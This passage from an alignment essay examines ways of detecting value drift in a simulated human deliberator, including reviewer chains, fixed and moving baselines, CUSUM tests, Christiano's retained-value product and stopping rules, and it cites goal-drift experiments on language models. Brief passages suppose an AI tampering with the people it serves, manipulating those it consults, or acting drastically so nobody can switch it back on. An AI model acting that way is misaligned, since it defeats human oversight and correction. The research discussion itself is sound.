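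One reader objected that the scheme makes errors more likely on questions that each reviewer usually gets wrong. If five independent reviewers are each wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 84% of the time. Christiano accepts that voting can't fix such cases. He says that if ten copies of him met the same clever argument for sabotage, all ten would become saboteurs. He leaves this problem to security amplification, which splits up the argument so that no copy sees all of it.

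The same reader asked where the chance failures would come from if the rest of the scheme already ensured that every copy received only safe messages. The question is even harder to answer for a deterministic simulation, where a copy fails only if something in her starting state or her reading causes it. Most of the deliberator's failures would probably depend on what she reads, and copies who read the same thing would tend to fail together. Christiano thought reliability amplification was probably possible, but warned that if it didn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful system out of weak but trustworthy parts.

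### A chain of reviewers

The definition could save a checkpoint every ten years and have each stage judge the next, so that no fresh copy has to judge two hundred years of work at once. The copy from year 190 reads what the deliberator concluded by year 200 and decides whether to accept it. If she rejects it, the deliberation restarts from her checkpoint with some change in its inputs.

A copy of the deliberator from a few years earlier can follow her argument because the copy already knows almost everything she knew when she wrote it. A chain of such copies replaces one long inferential distance, to use Yudkowsky's term, with many short ones. This should work well against sudden changes. If the deliberator developed a delusion in year 195, the copy from year 190 would have a good chance of noticing.

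But no one in the chain compares the end with the beginning. Suppose each reviewer accepts any change in values up to a size d. After N stages the only guarantee is that

|v_N − v_0| ≤ N · d.

A tolerance of 0.05 per stage allows the deliberator's values to reach 1, or repellent, on the earlier scale in twenty stages, or two hundred years. If her values moved by the full 0.05 each time but in random directions, they would typically take about four hundred stages to get that far. Steady drift in one direction is the more serious danger, and each reviewer has already drifted almost as far as the person she is judging.

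A stricter tolerance slows value drift, but it also stops the deliberator from changing her mind quickly when she discovers something important. If she learned in one afternoon that fish feel pain, a strict reviewer might reject the discovery while approving a gradual loss of sympathy over the next five centuries.

The definition could combine both kinds of review. The previous stage would judge every conclusion, and a fresh copy from s₀ would also judge every tenth one. The fresh copy would catch some of the slow drift that review by the previous stage misses. But she would have to understand a century of unfamiliar argument, which the older copy would have to teach her.

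## Measuring drift against a baseline

Reviewers who know the deliberator well can approve every step of a gradual drift, and a fresh copy of her who sees how much she has changed may not understand why. The definition could instead give her the same test at the start and at regular intervals, and raise an alarm if the results change too much. No one can persuade a test, and it yields a number that the rest of the definition can use. But the designers have to decide in advance what to test, which earlier state to compare with, and how much change is too much.

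### What could be measured

The obvious candidate is a fixed list of moral questions. The volunteer rates, say, a hundred cases on a scale from 0 to 1 before the deliberation starts, and the deliberator rates them again every year. If a_i(t) is her answer to question i in year t, her drift is the average change:

d(t) = (1/100) · Σ_i |a_i(t) − a_i(0)|.

Some of this will be noise, because people's answers to moral questions may vary with mood or whim. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) tested for this by asking the same people ten times in two weeks which patient should get a kidney when only one is available, changing only the order of presentation. With an emulation, the noise is easy to reduce, because the definition can average the answers of a thousand copies of the deliberator, interviewed in different moods. The original deliberator never sees the questions, so she can't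 memorize her old answers.

However, a very precise test also picks up every harmless change, such as her discovery that fish feel pain. Conditional questions would filter out some of these. For example, her answer to "If fish felt pain as dogs do, would it be wrong to let them suffocate?" should stay the same after she studies their nervous systems, unless her values have also changed. Any list of questions may favour certain values, though.

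Tests of reasoning and memory are less contentious. The computer could ask her to find a planted error in a proof, or to recall what she did last week, and check her answer against its log. These tests would detect insanity but not value drift.

Tests of consistency come somewhere in between. If the deliberator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, her preferences form a cycle, and no ranking fits them. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry et al., 2024) reports an early experiment that looked for such cycles in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two language models that are now outdated. The researchers drew 50 random sets of six cards from the game Dominion and asked each model which card in each pair it would rather have. GPT-4's preferences contained far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the researchers pointed out a cycle, GPT-4 always chose to remove it, while GPT-3.5-turbo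 sometimes kept it.

A careful deliberator would presumably remove the cycles in her preferences too, and this would count as drift if her later answers were compared with her first ones. She could break a cycle of three by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal would produce a different ranking.

The definition could also use the state of the simulated brain instead of her answers. Every new memory adds to the total difference between s_t and s₀, so the measure has to pick out changes that go with values. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, did something similar for three language models. They had each model answer 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded its average internal activity in each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from its activity in its normal role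 as an assistant. The model's position along the resulting direction gives a single number for how far it has moved from its usual character.

The number correlated only moderately, between 0.39 and 0.52, with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. Angels and demons were about equally far from the assistant, though the demons gave more harmful answers. A deliberator who became a saint might likewise be as far from s₀ as one who became a fanatic. To tell them apart, the designers would need recordings of the volunteer's brain with her values corrupted, which they won't have. She could pretend to be a fanatic, but pretending may look quite different in the brain from being one.

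The remaining option is to ask the person what she thinks of who she has become. Christiano based a scoring scheme on this, but like the other measures, it depends on which two states are compared.

### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline compares every later state with the first one, using |v_t − v_0|. A moving baseline compares each state with a recent one, using |v_t − v_{t−1}|.

A moving baseline can miss slow drift, just as a chain of reviewers can. If the deliberator drifts 0.005 a year in one direction, on the earlier scale where 1 means repellent, an alarm set to go off at 0.01 a year never will. An alarm set at 0.3 from a fixed baseline goes off in year 60.

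Small steps of drift accumulate in language models under pressure. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' total moral deviation often grew roughly linearly over a moderate number of hostile exchanges, fastest in DeepSeek-v3 and slowest in LLaMA-3-8B. However, those models faced someone trying to corrupt them, and the deliberator may not.

A fixed baseline has the opposite fault, because good changes accumulate too. A thousand years of sound learning might take her far from where she began, and that would set off the alarm. The designers could relax the limit over time, for example by allowing 0.3 in the first century and another 0.1 in each later one. But then a drift of 0.001 a year would never set off the alarm, even though it would make her values repellent in a thousand years.

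The definition could also use a control group by starting a thousand runs from s₀, each with its library in a different order, and comparing every run with the average of the others at the same age. Growth that nearly all the runs share doesn't count as drift, while an obsession that one run picked up by accident stands out. But a control group, like a panel of fresh copies, can't reveal a fault that all its members share.

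A baseline can also be taken too late to catch a change in values. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played characters based on profiles from the World Values Survey. The researchers compared each character's values over its whole history with those in its first two conversations. By the stricter of two criteria, the share of characters that drifted ranged from 1.9% with GPT-4o to 6.4% with Gemma-4-E4B. But across all the models, some combinations of values that were rare in the survey samples became more common in the final profiles. Because so few characters drifted after the second conversation, much of this shift had presumably happened by then.

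Similarly, a comparison with s₀ can't reveal an error in s₀. If the emulation is less sympathetic than the volunteer from the first day, it will still match its own baseline. The definition should therefore also include a comparison of the deliberator's answers with those the volunteer gave in person.

### Christiano's product of retained value

Christiano's scheme compares a person with who she was an hour ago, but keeps a running total of the differences. He proposed it for deliberation by real people, in which an AI would keep a group of them safe, preserve as many of their options as it could, let them think for as long as they liked, and then do what they decided. But if the AI's goal is whatever these people conclude, the easiest way to achieve it may be to change the people. Its utility therefore has to fall if it damages them or lets anyone else do so.

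For this, Christiano relied on preferences that don't require much wisdom. A person may have no idea what should happen to distant galaxies, but she knows she would rather not break her neck in the next hour, and that if she asks for a hamburger she wants to get one. Using these preferences, she looks at the person she actually became and states what share of her value was lost by replacing herself with that person. A loss of 0% means a perfect successor, and 100% means nothing of value remains. The loss over an ordinary hour should be tiny.

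Much later, when she has become wise enough to understand everything the original AI understood, she gives a final score. This runs from 0% for a barren universe to 100% for one that makes the best possible use of everything in it. If ℓ_i is the share lost in hour i, N the number of hours and S the final score, the AI's utility is

U = S · (1 − ℓ₁) · (1 − ℓ₂) · … · (1 − ℓ_N).

He multiplied the retained shares because adding them would let good hours make up for a catastrophe. If the AI killed the person in hour 5,000 and replaced her with a robot accomplice who was perfectly satisfied from then on, that one hour of total loss would barely change the average over a century, which has 876,600 hours. Multiplying the shares would reduce the whole score to zero.

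The product is also very sensitive to small losses that recur.

| Loss per hour | Left after a year | Left after a century | Left after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 99.99% | 99% | 92% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 42% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Multiplying the hourly reports reveals gradual drift only if she reports each small loss, and no one can judge an hour's change in herself to one part in a million. If she fails to notice a loss of one in 10,000 each hour and reports zero, the product stays at 100% for the whole century while almost everything she valued disappears.

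Reporting too much loss is less harmful, but it can give the AI a strong reason to hurry her. Suppose she always adds one in 10,000 to be safe. If all possible futures contain the same number of hours, this lowers their scores by the same factor, so the AI's ranking of them doesn't change. But ending the deliberation a year early would multiply the score by 2.4.

Christiano called this a starting proposal and thought his way of combining the numbers had a lot of problems. He set aside how to define or extract the hourly preferences, and for simplicity he ignored outcomes worse than a barren universe, which the scale can't express. When a reader asked whether the AI could make hidden changes that build up over time, he replied that any tampering serious enough to corrupt the person's final judgement should get a retained share of about zero when it happens. He acknowledged that this works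 only if whoever judges the hour understands everything relevant that the AI does, which he considered the heart of the safety problem. His reply is also less convincing if the AI spreads the tampering over 876,600 hours.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a later report that Christiano co-wrote, develops a related idea in which each person leaves her decisions to whoever she trusts most, usually herself in the near future, and that person does the same. The report mentions the danger of adverse selection, where the person someone picks is unusually likely to choose badly, and suggests that spreading the choice over several candidates may then be better.

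Discussing this version, Christiano conceded that someone who has become wiser may realize that her own past went wrong. If she reports it, the AI will favour a future in which she never exists, so she may prefer to say nothing. He thought it was unclear how to handle this.

The hourly scheme would be easier to apply to a simulated deliberator in some ways. No AI can tamper with her unless she simulates one. The definition can include a step that restores her as she was an hour ago and shows her who she became, so that the earlier self actually judges the later one. It could also include a step where a fresh copy from s₀ judges the whole period. If the hourly shares multiply to 95% but the fresh copy thinks only 10% is left, the deliberator may have lost a great deal in steps too small to notice, or she may have learned things that the fresh copy doesn't understand yet.

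### False alarms

Even a good alarm will sound mostly for harmless changes if harmful ones are rare. Suppose the deliberator goes through 1,000 changes of view, 10 of them harmful. The alarm catches 90% of the harmful changes but also sounds for 10% of the harmless ones. It therefore sounds 108 times, for 9 harmful changes and 99 harmless ones, so 11 out of 12 alarms are false.

If every alarm triggered a rollback, the deliberator would lose eleven harmless changes for each harmful one. Her best ideas would probably be among them, since a real discovery about animal minds changes her answers more than a bad mood does. To make even half the alarms genuine, the designers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.9%. Catching all the harmful changes instead of 90% would hardly affect the proportion of genuine alarms.

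A gentler design would have a fresh copy review every flagged change. If she had the same error rates as the alarm and her mistakes were independent of its mistakes, nearly half of the warnings she upheld would be genuine, but the alarm and the review together would miss about two of the ten harmful changes.

The 1% figure is an assumption, and the share of alarms that are genuine depends heavily on it. If 30% of changes were harmful, about four in five of the original alarms would be genuine. The designers can't measure the true rate unless they can already tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

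### Sequential tests

Testing repeatedly also produces false alarms. If a yearly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy deliberator has a 99.4% chance of setting it off at least once in a century. A sequential test avoids much of this problem by accumulating evidence over time instead of judging each result separately, as an ordinary test does. One of the best known is CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which factories use to detect when a machine is slightly out of adjustment.

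Let x_t be how far the deliberator moves in year t in some worrying direction, such as caring less about other people, measured in units of her typical random nudge. The test keeps a running score,

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + x_t − k),

and sounds the alarm when G_t goes above a limit h. Subtracting k each year tends to pull the score back to zero when her movements are random, but a steady push makes it climb. Each x_t compares her only with the year before, so the test makes a moving baseline sensitive to small steps that all go the same way.

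The table uses the earlier nudges of 0.01 a year and sets k at 0.5. The waiting times are averages from a standard approximation, and each distance is how far the push would have moved her by the end of that wait.

| Steady push per year | Wait if h = 5 | Distance moved | Wait if h = 10 | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a false alarm) | 940 years | – | 140,000 years | – |
| 0.01 | 10 years | 0.1 | 20 years | 0.2 |
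| 0.005 | 38 years | 0.2 | 125 years | 0.6 |
| 0.0025 | 140 years | 0.4 | 2,100 years | 5 |

CUSUM detects a push of 0.01 in ten years, whereas a test that judged each year separately, with one false alarm every 940 years, would take about 50. The last year the CUSUM score was zero is also a rough guide to when the push began, which helps in choosing a checkpoint.

With h at 5, a deliberation of ten thousand years would still produce about ten false alarms, and more if the definition monitored several directions at once. Raising h to 10 almost eliminates them and only doubles the wait for a strong push. But a push of 0.0025 a year would make her values repellent after four hundred years, long before the alarm was likely to sound. The designers have to choose which speed of drift they most want to detect.

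### Experiments on language models

Nobody can try any of this on an emulated person, but several groups have measured drift in language models. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each model a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund, and then sent it emails and news articles that favoured profit. They also ran each model with the same goal and no pressure as a baseline. A model that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure had a drift score of 0.2. They repeated each test with 20 random variations.

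When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimize emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profit. Emphatic instructions to ignore everything else reduced the drift considerably.

In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while and then return to minimizing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks afterwards, even after 64 rounds of pursuing profit, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models tended to drift more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong ones. A test for the deliberator should therefore check both how she judges new cases and whether she drops old commitments when her views change.

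On the basic test in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini and was given the record of that model drifting over 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Handover notes carry a similar danger, because a successor who would not have drifted by herself may continue the drift she reads in them.

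The effect was much weaker in a second setting, an emergency room where the models had to rank patients. They were instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to put the sickest first. The drift score was the share of pairs ranked contrary to the instructions. A model that came to rank the sickest patients first would therefore count as having drifted, though many people would call this an improvement.

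The evidence is mixed on whether a model's own account of its goal is a good measure of drift. Arike and colleagues asked models to state their goals at the end of a run, and those that drifted more misstated their goals more often. But Menon and colleagues found several models that identified the right goal and still failed to follow it, investing new money correctly but keeping the old stocks. A deliberator might likewise sincerely report that she had lost nothing while acting on values she no longer professed.

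Giving a model time to think can also hide drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compared models given extra training that was 75% harmful with models whose extra training wasn't harmful. On questions about self-interest, the harmful training lowered the share of acceptable answers by 21 percentage points when the models answered immediately, but by only 5 points when they first reasoned for a few sentences. This is partly because reasoning brought every model closer to a perfect score, leaving less room for a difference. It would be sensible to ask the deliberator for some immediate answers as well as considered ones, although the considered ones may represent her values better.

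Drift can also look like convergence. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), researchers told models at the start of a conversation to be either strongly benevolent or strongly the opposite. Across 100 questions, both groups moved towards neutral, probably because the opening instruction had worn off. If two deliberators with opposite values came together like this, an optimist might conclude that reflection was leading them to the truth.

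Lu and colleagues used their measure of character to track models through conversations of up to 15 turns. Models stayed near their usual character when they helped with coding or writing. They moved away from it when a simulated user talked about emotional problems or pressed them on whether AI is self-aware. But a model's position depended much more on the user's latest message than on its previous position, so this drift is more like a temporary response than a lasting change in values.

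The researchers also prevented much of the drift by limiting how far the models' internal activity could move along the axis. This cut harmful answers to manipulative prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable on the researchers' tests. Doing the same to the deliberator's brain would stop her from changing in that respect even when she had a good reason to.

All of this is weak evidence about an emulated human. Most of the experiments measure how well a model keeps to a goal or role that someone has just given it, but the volunteer's concern for suffering isn't an instruction she could lose track of. Arike and colleagues also found signs that their models drifted by copying the pattern of earlier replies. When they replaced the period of pursuing profit with equally long meaningless text, the models mostly drifted much less. When they kept the prompts but replaced the model's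 replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies.

People also imitate their past behaviour, but they form lasting memories and habits, while a model's underlying network doesn't normally change during a conversation. The timescales are also very different. The longest runs in the investment experiments were over 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which the deliberator could read in about five hours. The results would be more relevant if the designers trained a language model to imitate the volunteer instead of emulating a brain.

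## Stopping rules fixed in advance

Alarms and reviewers can catch a deliberation that has gone wrong, but the AI also needs to know when the deliberation is over and which of the deliberator's drafts counts. The deliberator knows the state of her work better than anyone, but isolation or drift may have damaged the judgement she would use to decide. She could become convinced that her theory explains away every objection and think she has finished too soon, or become so terrified of making a mistake that she never thinks she has finished.

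Suppose a sane deliberator has a chance s each year of finishing and entering her utility function, and a chance h of slipping into a delusion she can't escape. Deluded deliberators also enter a function sooner or later. The share of outputs that come from deluded deliberators is then

h / (h + s).

If a sane deliberator would take a thousand years on average to finish the work, and her risk of delusion is 0.1% a year, she has a 50% chance of becoming deluded before she finishes. If the process stopped after fifty years, whatever she thought, the chance of ending with a deluded deliberator would be only 5%, though she probably wouldn't have finished. The designers therefore have to set the stopping rule before she starts.

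### A fixed length or a fixed budget

The simplest rule sets a date that the deliberator cannot change, such as the end of year 500. The date has no connection with her work, so it may arrive when she is halfway through replacing one theory with another. It helps if the AI reads the last draft she marked as complete, instead of whatever is at the terminal when the date arrives.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that Christiano's proposal only replaces the question of right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but the essay doubts that anyone has strong enough intuitions about how long a simulation should run. It accepts that the deliberator's moral philosophy might eventually become stable, so that the exact stopping date would hardly matter. But that stability could depend on other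 choices, such as whether her environment includes periodic stress tests. Christiano would let the reflection continue long enough that we expect it to have converged, so we have to form that expectation before it begins.

A limit in years doesn't limit how much thinking a simulated person can do, because she can run as many copies of herself as she likes. A budget of computing steps limits the total across all copies. If the budget equals a million years of one mind, she can think alone for a million years or have a million copies think for a year. But one badly written program could use up the whole budget while she sleeps.

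A budget that limits the number of elementary steps also guarantees that the process has a last state. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them. If she asks an idealized computer for the result of such a program, and the rule F has to wait for the answer, there may be no next state.

### The best length in a simple model

A small model shows what the choice of length depends on. It is only an illustration. Suppose that the deliberator's output would be worth 1 if she understood everything relevant, and that she closes a fraction k of the remaining gap each year. Derangement strikes at a constant rate h, and a deranged output is worth nothing. The expected value after T years is

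(1 − e^(−kT)) · e^(−hT),

which is highest at

T = ln(1 + k/h) / k.

The table sets k at 0.1 a year.

| Risk of derangement, h, per year | Best length | Expected value then | Expected value after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 years | 0.25 | almost nothing |
| 0.01 | 24 years | 0.72 | almost nothing |
| 0.001 | 46 years | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 0.0001 | 69 years | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The best lengths are much shorter than the centuries that Christiano's proposal allows, and making the deliberator ten times safer adds only about 23 years. Misjudging the risk lowers the result fairly little. If the designers plan for a risk of 0.001 and the true risk is 0.01, they stop at 46 years and get 0.62 instead of 0.72. Misjudging the speed of insight can lower it more. If the speed k is really 0.01 and the risk h is 0.001, the best length is 240 years, and stopping at 46 gives 0.35 instead of 0.72.

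The most important omission is that a deranged output may be far worse than nothing. If it is worth −L, the best length becomes

T = ln((1 + k/h) / (1 + L)) / k.

With k = 0.1 and h = 0.01, the best length for the deliberation falls from 24 years to 17 if the loss is as large as the possible gain (L = 1). If the loss is ten times the gain, the best length is zero, so the designers shouldn't start.

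The model also treats derangement as sudden, although values can drift gradually. It assumes that insight comes fastest at the beginning, but some discoveries may need a century of preparation. It also leaves out resets, and with monthly resets h would become the risk that a lasting corruption enters the notes. At the earlier figure of 1 in 10,000 per handover, the best length would be about 44 years.

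Another omitted reason to prefer shorter deliberations is that the AI has to predict the result, and a longer process is probably harder to predict. Early readers of Christiano's proposal worried that the AI might use enormous resources trying to work out the result.

### Stopping when her conclusions settle

The designers could end the deliberation when her conclusions stop changing, rather than at a guessed date. If reflection leads to a single answer, this rule gives her as long as she needs to approach it.

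But an obsession also looks like convergence. In the earlier example of the two schools of ethics, after a thousand months, another month of study always changes each school's share of the arguments by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A rule that ended runs once monthly changes were that small would end every run by then, whichever school was ahead.

*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a post on LessWrong, gives a more general reason for distrust. Someone who revises her morality until she no longer wants to change it is using that same morality to decide when to stop. She starts from her original intuitions, but the final test doesn't check the result against them. If she ends up with a terrible morality, we can be fairly sure she won't want to change it.

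The post also argues that errors tend to end the process too early, because a mistake that leads to a stable position never gets corrected. Its example is someone trying to reconcile preserving human cultures with individual freedom. The balance is delicate, and abandoning one of the two values would make everything easier, but she would then be unlikely to return to that value. Suppose that each year she has a 0.1% chance of finding a real balance and a 1% chance of abandoning a value, and that either outcome ends the process. Then ten out of eleven runs end with a value missing.

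One possible remedy, raised in the comments on the post, is to require the final values to be about as complex as human ones. This would catch a deliberator who had reduced ethics to a slogan. But a commenter pointed out that consistency and simplicity are hard to separate. If someone stops applying different moral rules to different races, her morality becomes both more consistent and simpler.

Another commenter suggested stopping when the drawbacks of continuing outweigh the further improvement. This makes sense for people who could be acting on their values instead of refining them. In a hypothetical deliberation, the only drawback of another century is additional risk, so the designers have to estimate the same quantities as in the model.

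A convergence rule may also never stop the deliberation, for example if her views repeat in a thirty-year cycle. But if the rule happened to compare her answers every thirty years, they would match perfectly and the deliberation would stop at the first comparison.

### Stopping when someone is satisfied

If the deliberation ends when the deliberator announces that she has finished, instead of on a set date, she can avoid stopping in the middle of an argument. But the designers would have to worry about ordinary impulses as well as delusion. If she had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of making this announcement in a moment of boredom or despair, she would have a 67% chance of doing so within thirty years.

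Requiring her to repeat the announcement exactly a year later would reduce this to about 1 in 9,000, if her impulses on the two days were independent. It wouldn't help much against value drift, because a fanatic would be just as sure a year later. She may also put off finishing because it ends her life, or finish early because she is lonely.

If a reviewer instead stops the process when she likes the result, she biases the result even if she never speaks to the deliberator. Suppose the deliberator's opinion on some question wanders at random, with the earlier yearly nudges of 0.01, and the reviewer wants it to move by 0.3 in one direction. After exactly 10,000 years, it would be past that point in 38% of runs. If she can stop the process the first time the opinion gets there within those 10,000 years, she gets the result she wants in 76% of runs. Statisticians call this optional stopping,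 and it is why a researcher shouldn't keep collecting data until the results look good.

### The default output

The definition could also specify that an alarm ends the deliberation and that a default output, written in advance by the designers, is used instead. Unlike a rollback, this doesn't repeat the deliberation until some run passes. But a false alarm would throw away a healthy deliberation. The more sensitive of the two CUSUM tests gave a false alarm every 940 years on average, so it would abort about two-thirds of healthy thousand-year deliberations. The less sensitive one would abort fewer than 1%.

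The process needs a default output because the deliberator may run out of time before entering anything at the terminal, or may enter something that isn't a utility function.

The most neutral default is a constant, which gives every state of the world the same number. It adds the same amount to the expected value of every action, so it can't influence the AI's choice. In the first section's table, replacing the deranged deliberator's function with a constant would have made the AI choose Action B instead of Action C, and Action B does best on the two sane candidates. With a constant, the AI acts as if the process succeeded, as long as it thinks success is possible. But if it becomes certain that the process failed, it rates all its actions as equally good, including terrible ones.

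The default could instead reward the AI for switching itself off, but then the size of the reward matters. In the same example, suppose switching off is worth 100 under the default and nothing under the two sane functions. Switching off then has an expected value of 10, compared with 5.1 for Action B, so the AI switches itself off despite being 90% sure that a sane answer exists. It might also do something drastic first to make sure nobody could switch it back on.

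An old draft is another possibility, but choosing one is as hard as choosing a checkpoint for a rollback. Using the volunteer's utility function from the first day avoids drift, but it brings back the problem that indirect normativity was supposed to solve.

The AI could also go back to living people for instructions. Leake suggested a similar output for the volunteer in QACI. If the volunteer decided that no utility function over worlds was worth maximizing, she could write one that favours building an assistant that stays under human control and helps people design a better scheme. Consulting living people seems a better default than a constant if the AI knows that the process failed. But the AI could manipulate the people it consults, a risk from which the hypothetical deliberator is protected.

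A deliberator who knows the default can get it on purpose by setting off the alarm. If she dreads the default, she has a reason to hide her symptoms. The designers should therefore avoid making the default especially attractive or frightening to her, which again favours a bland one.

### Termination and definability in QACI

In QACI, the volunteer's answer on each version of the day decides whether another version follows, so the designers don't set the number of steps. Leake sees this as an advantage because the volunteer can take essentially as long as she wants, whereas in the real world someone else may build a dangerous AI first.

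The chain might never end. Each version who reads her predecessors' notes may decide that one more day would help, and since they are all the same person on the same day, her successors will probably agree. She could number each message and ask later versions to stop at 10,000, but nothing forces them to.

The formal version does provide for unreadable answers. Leake and Persson treat an answer that isn't valid mathematics, such as the word "hello", as having no value, and discard it. For each hypothesis about the universe and the volunteer's place in it, the definition then rescales the weights of the remaining answers to add up to one. A hypothesis with no readable answers contributes nothing. If no hypothesis has any readable answers, and the definition combines the results by averaging, every action scores zero. The default is therefore a constant, though Leake and Persson don't describe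 it that way.

Rescaling the weights keeps a hypothesis from counting for less merely because its answer is harder to find, but it can give failed deliberations too much influence. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. Under one, all the answers are readable and sound. Under the other, 99% of the weight is on nonsense and 1% is on a hijacked answer. After rescaling, the hijacked answer has as much influence as all the sound ones combined. If the nonsense counted as a constant instead, the hijacked answer would have about 1% of the influence.

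In a forum exchange with Leake, a reader suggested choosing one hypothesis at random instead of averaging. If 5% of the weight were on hypotheses where the process had turned malicious, the AI would have a 95% chance of avoiding them entirely but a 5% chance of acting entirely on one of them. By contrast, averaging scores between 0 and 1 limits how much those hypotheses can affect the ranking.

The same reader raised the more basic objection that no answer can refer to QACI itself. The chain works only if the volunteer can write formulas that refer to the whole process, including eval, the rule that gives each formula its value. But Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. The reader concluded that the language of answers must be weaker than the language in which the designers define eval.

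A simple case shows the difficulty. Recall that V(q) is the value of the volunteer's answer to the message q. Suppose that every value must be 0 or 1, and that she answers q with "1 − V(q)". Then

V(q) = 1 − V(q),

which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. If she answers "V(q)" instead, both satisfy it. An endless chain has a similar defect, because V(q₀) = V(q₁) = V(q₂) = … is true whatever the common value is.

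This problem affects even a sensible volunteer who would never play such a trick. If her language can't express a call to the next day, the deliberation lasts only one day. If the designers assume that it can, their definition may be contradictory, which would leave the AI with no goal to make guesses about.

The reader thought the most elegant repair was to build the definition up in levels that continue beyond the finite numbers, which gives a separate QACI for each level. The finite levels are enough to show how this works. Let V₀ be the default for every message, and allow answers at each level to refer only to the level below:

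V_n(q) = eval(A(q)), with every V in the answer read as V_{n−1}.

A chain that ends after m steps has the same result at every level above m. An endless chain produces the default. If the default is 0, the answer "1 − V(q)" gives 1 at odd levels and 0 at even levels, so its result depends on an arbitrary choice.

This seems to meet the objection, but the designers have to choose a level, and a finite level is the maximum number of days the chain can last, so they would have to give up Leake's open-ended chain. They could instead require every answer to be a program with a budget of steps. But the full definition covers infinitely many hypotheses, so a program could call only an approximation of it.

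### Binding a later self

Fixing a stopping rule in advance is a form of precommitment, in which someone limits her later choices because she expects to choose badly. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged to be freed.

The social theorist Jon Elster built an account of imperfect rationality around this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He argues that to bind themselves, people must set up some process in the outside world that will hold them to a resolution, because making the resolution isn't enough. A stopping date in the definition holds a deliberator as the ropes held Ulysses, whereas her promise to herself to stop after a century is only a resolution.

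Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* explains why the earlier self has to choose the stopping point. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, since he would still be almost perfectly peaceful and could give the money to charity. He would take up to five such pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is only 95% as reluctant as the original and is comfortable going down to 90%. If each new Gandhi accepts another 5%, he eventually becomes a murderer.

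Alexander's solution is a Schelling fence, an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. At 95% he will want to move the limit to 90%, and the friend's threat is meant to stop him.

Alexander also describes trying to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10 they seem worth it again. It helps to see the choice as one between stopping at midnight and probably playing all night, because no later time stands out as a stopping point. The versions of the volunteer in QACI are in much the same position when they consider taking another day. If they have to rely on a limit they set themselves, 10,000 days is better than 9,713 because a round number stands out. A limit built into QACI's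 definition doesn't need to stand out, because they can't cross it.

The deliberator's case is harder than Gandhi's in one respect, because he knows what each pill does and she doesn't know whether another year will bring insight or drift. A binding stopping date may therefore let a less informed person overrule a wiser one. The volunteer knows almost nothing about long deliberation on her first day, and by year 50, when the date stops her, she may be about to see what was wrong with all her earlier work. Elster himself argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions often bind others, such as later generations, rather than themselves, and the designers of a deliberation likewise bind someone else.

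Ulysses had a good reply to this objection. He knew in advance that the song would make him want to steer towards the rocks, and that this wish would not come from having learned anything. The volunteer can say the same about some failures, such as a delusion that would make her want to continue or stop for bad reasons, but not about every disagreement with her later self. This supports limiting how long she thinks more strongly than limiting what she may conclude. A fixed end date excludes conclusions that take longer to reach, but otherwise applies equally to all of them.

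The rule could also let a wiser deliberator argue for more time. The deliberation might end after 50 years unless a fresh copy, who hasn't lived through them, agrees to another 50, with repeated extensions allowed up to an absolute limit of 300 years. The limit is necessary because each extension is a little like another of Gandhi's pills, and the deliberator will get better at arguing for extensions.

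But the deliberator may not need an extension. If the definition accepts any utility function, she can write one that assigns high utility to whatever she would have concluded after another million years. The date then ends only the official deliberation, and the AI has to work out the result of a longer one, with whatever safeguards she chose to include. This could let her correct a date that was set too early, but it could also let her escape the limit if she had become deranged. The designers could forbid outputs that refer to further deliberation, but the ban would be hard to enforce because a long enough formula can describe her mind without mentioning her.

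## Who decides what counts as drift, and whether the checks assume the answer

Suppose the deliberator starts by thinking that a pig's pain matters, but much less than the same pain in a human. Three hundred years later she thinks that equal pains matter equally, whoever feels them. Animals vastly outnumber humans, so her utility function might now have the AI spend most of its effort on them. Any alarm or reviewer has to classify the change in her view as either learning or drift.

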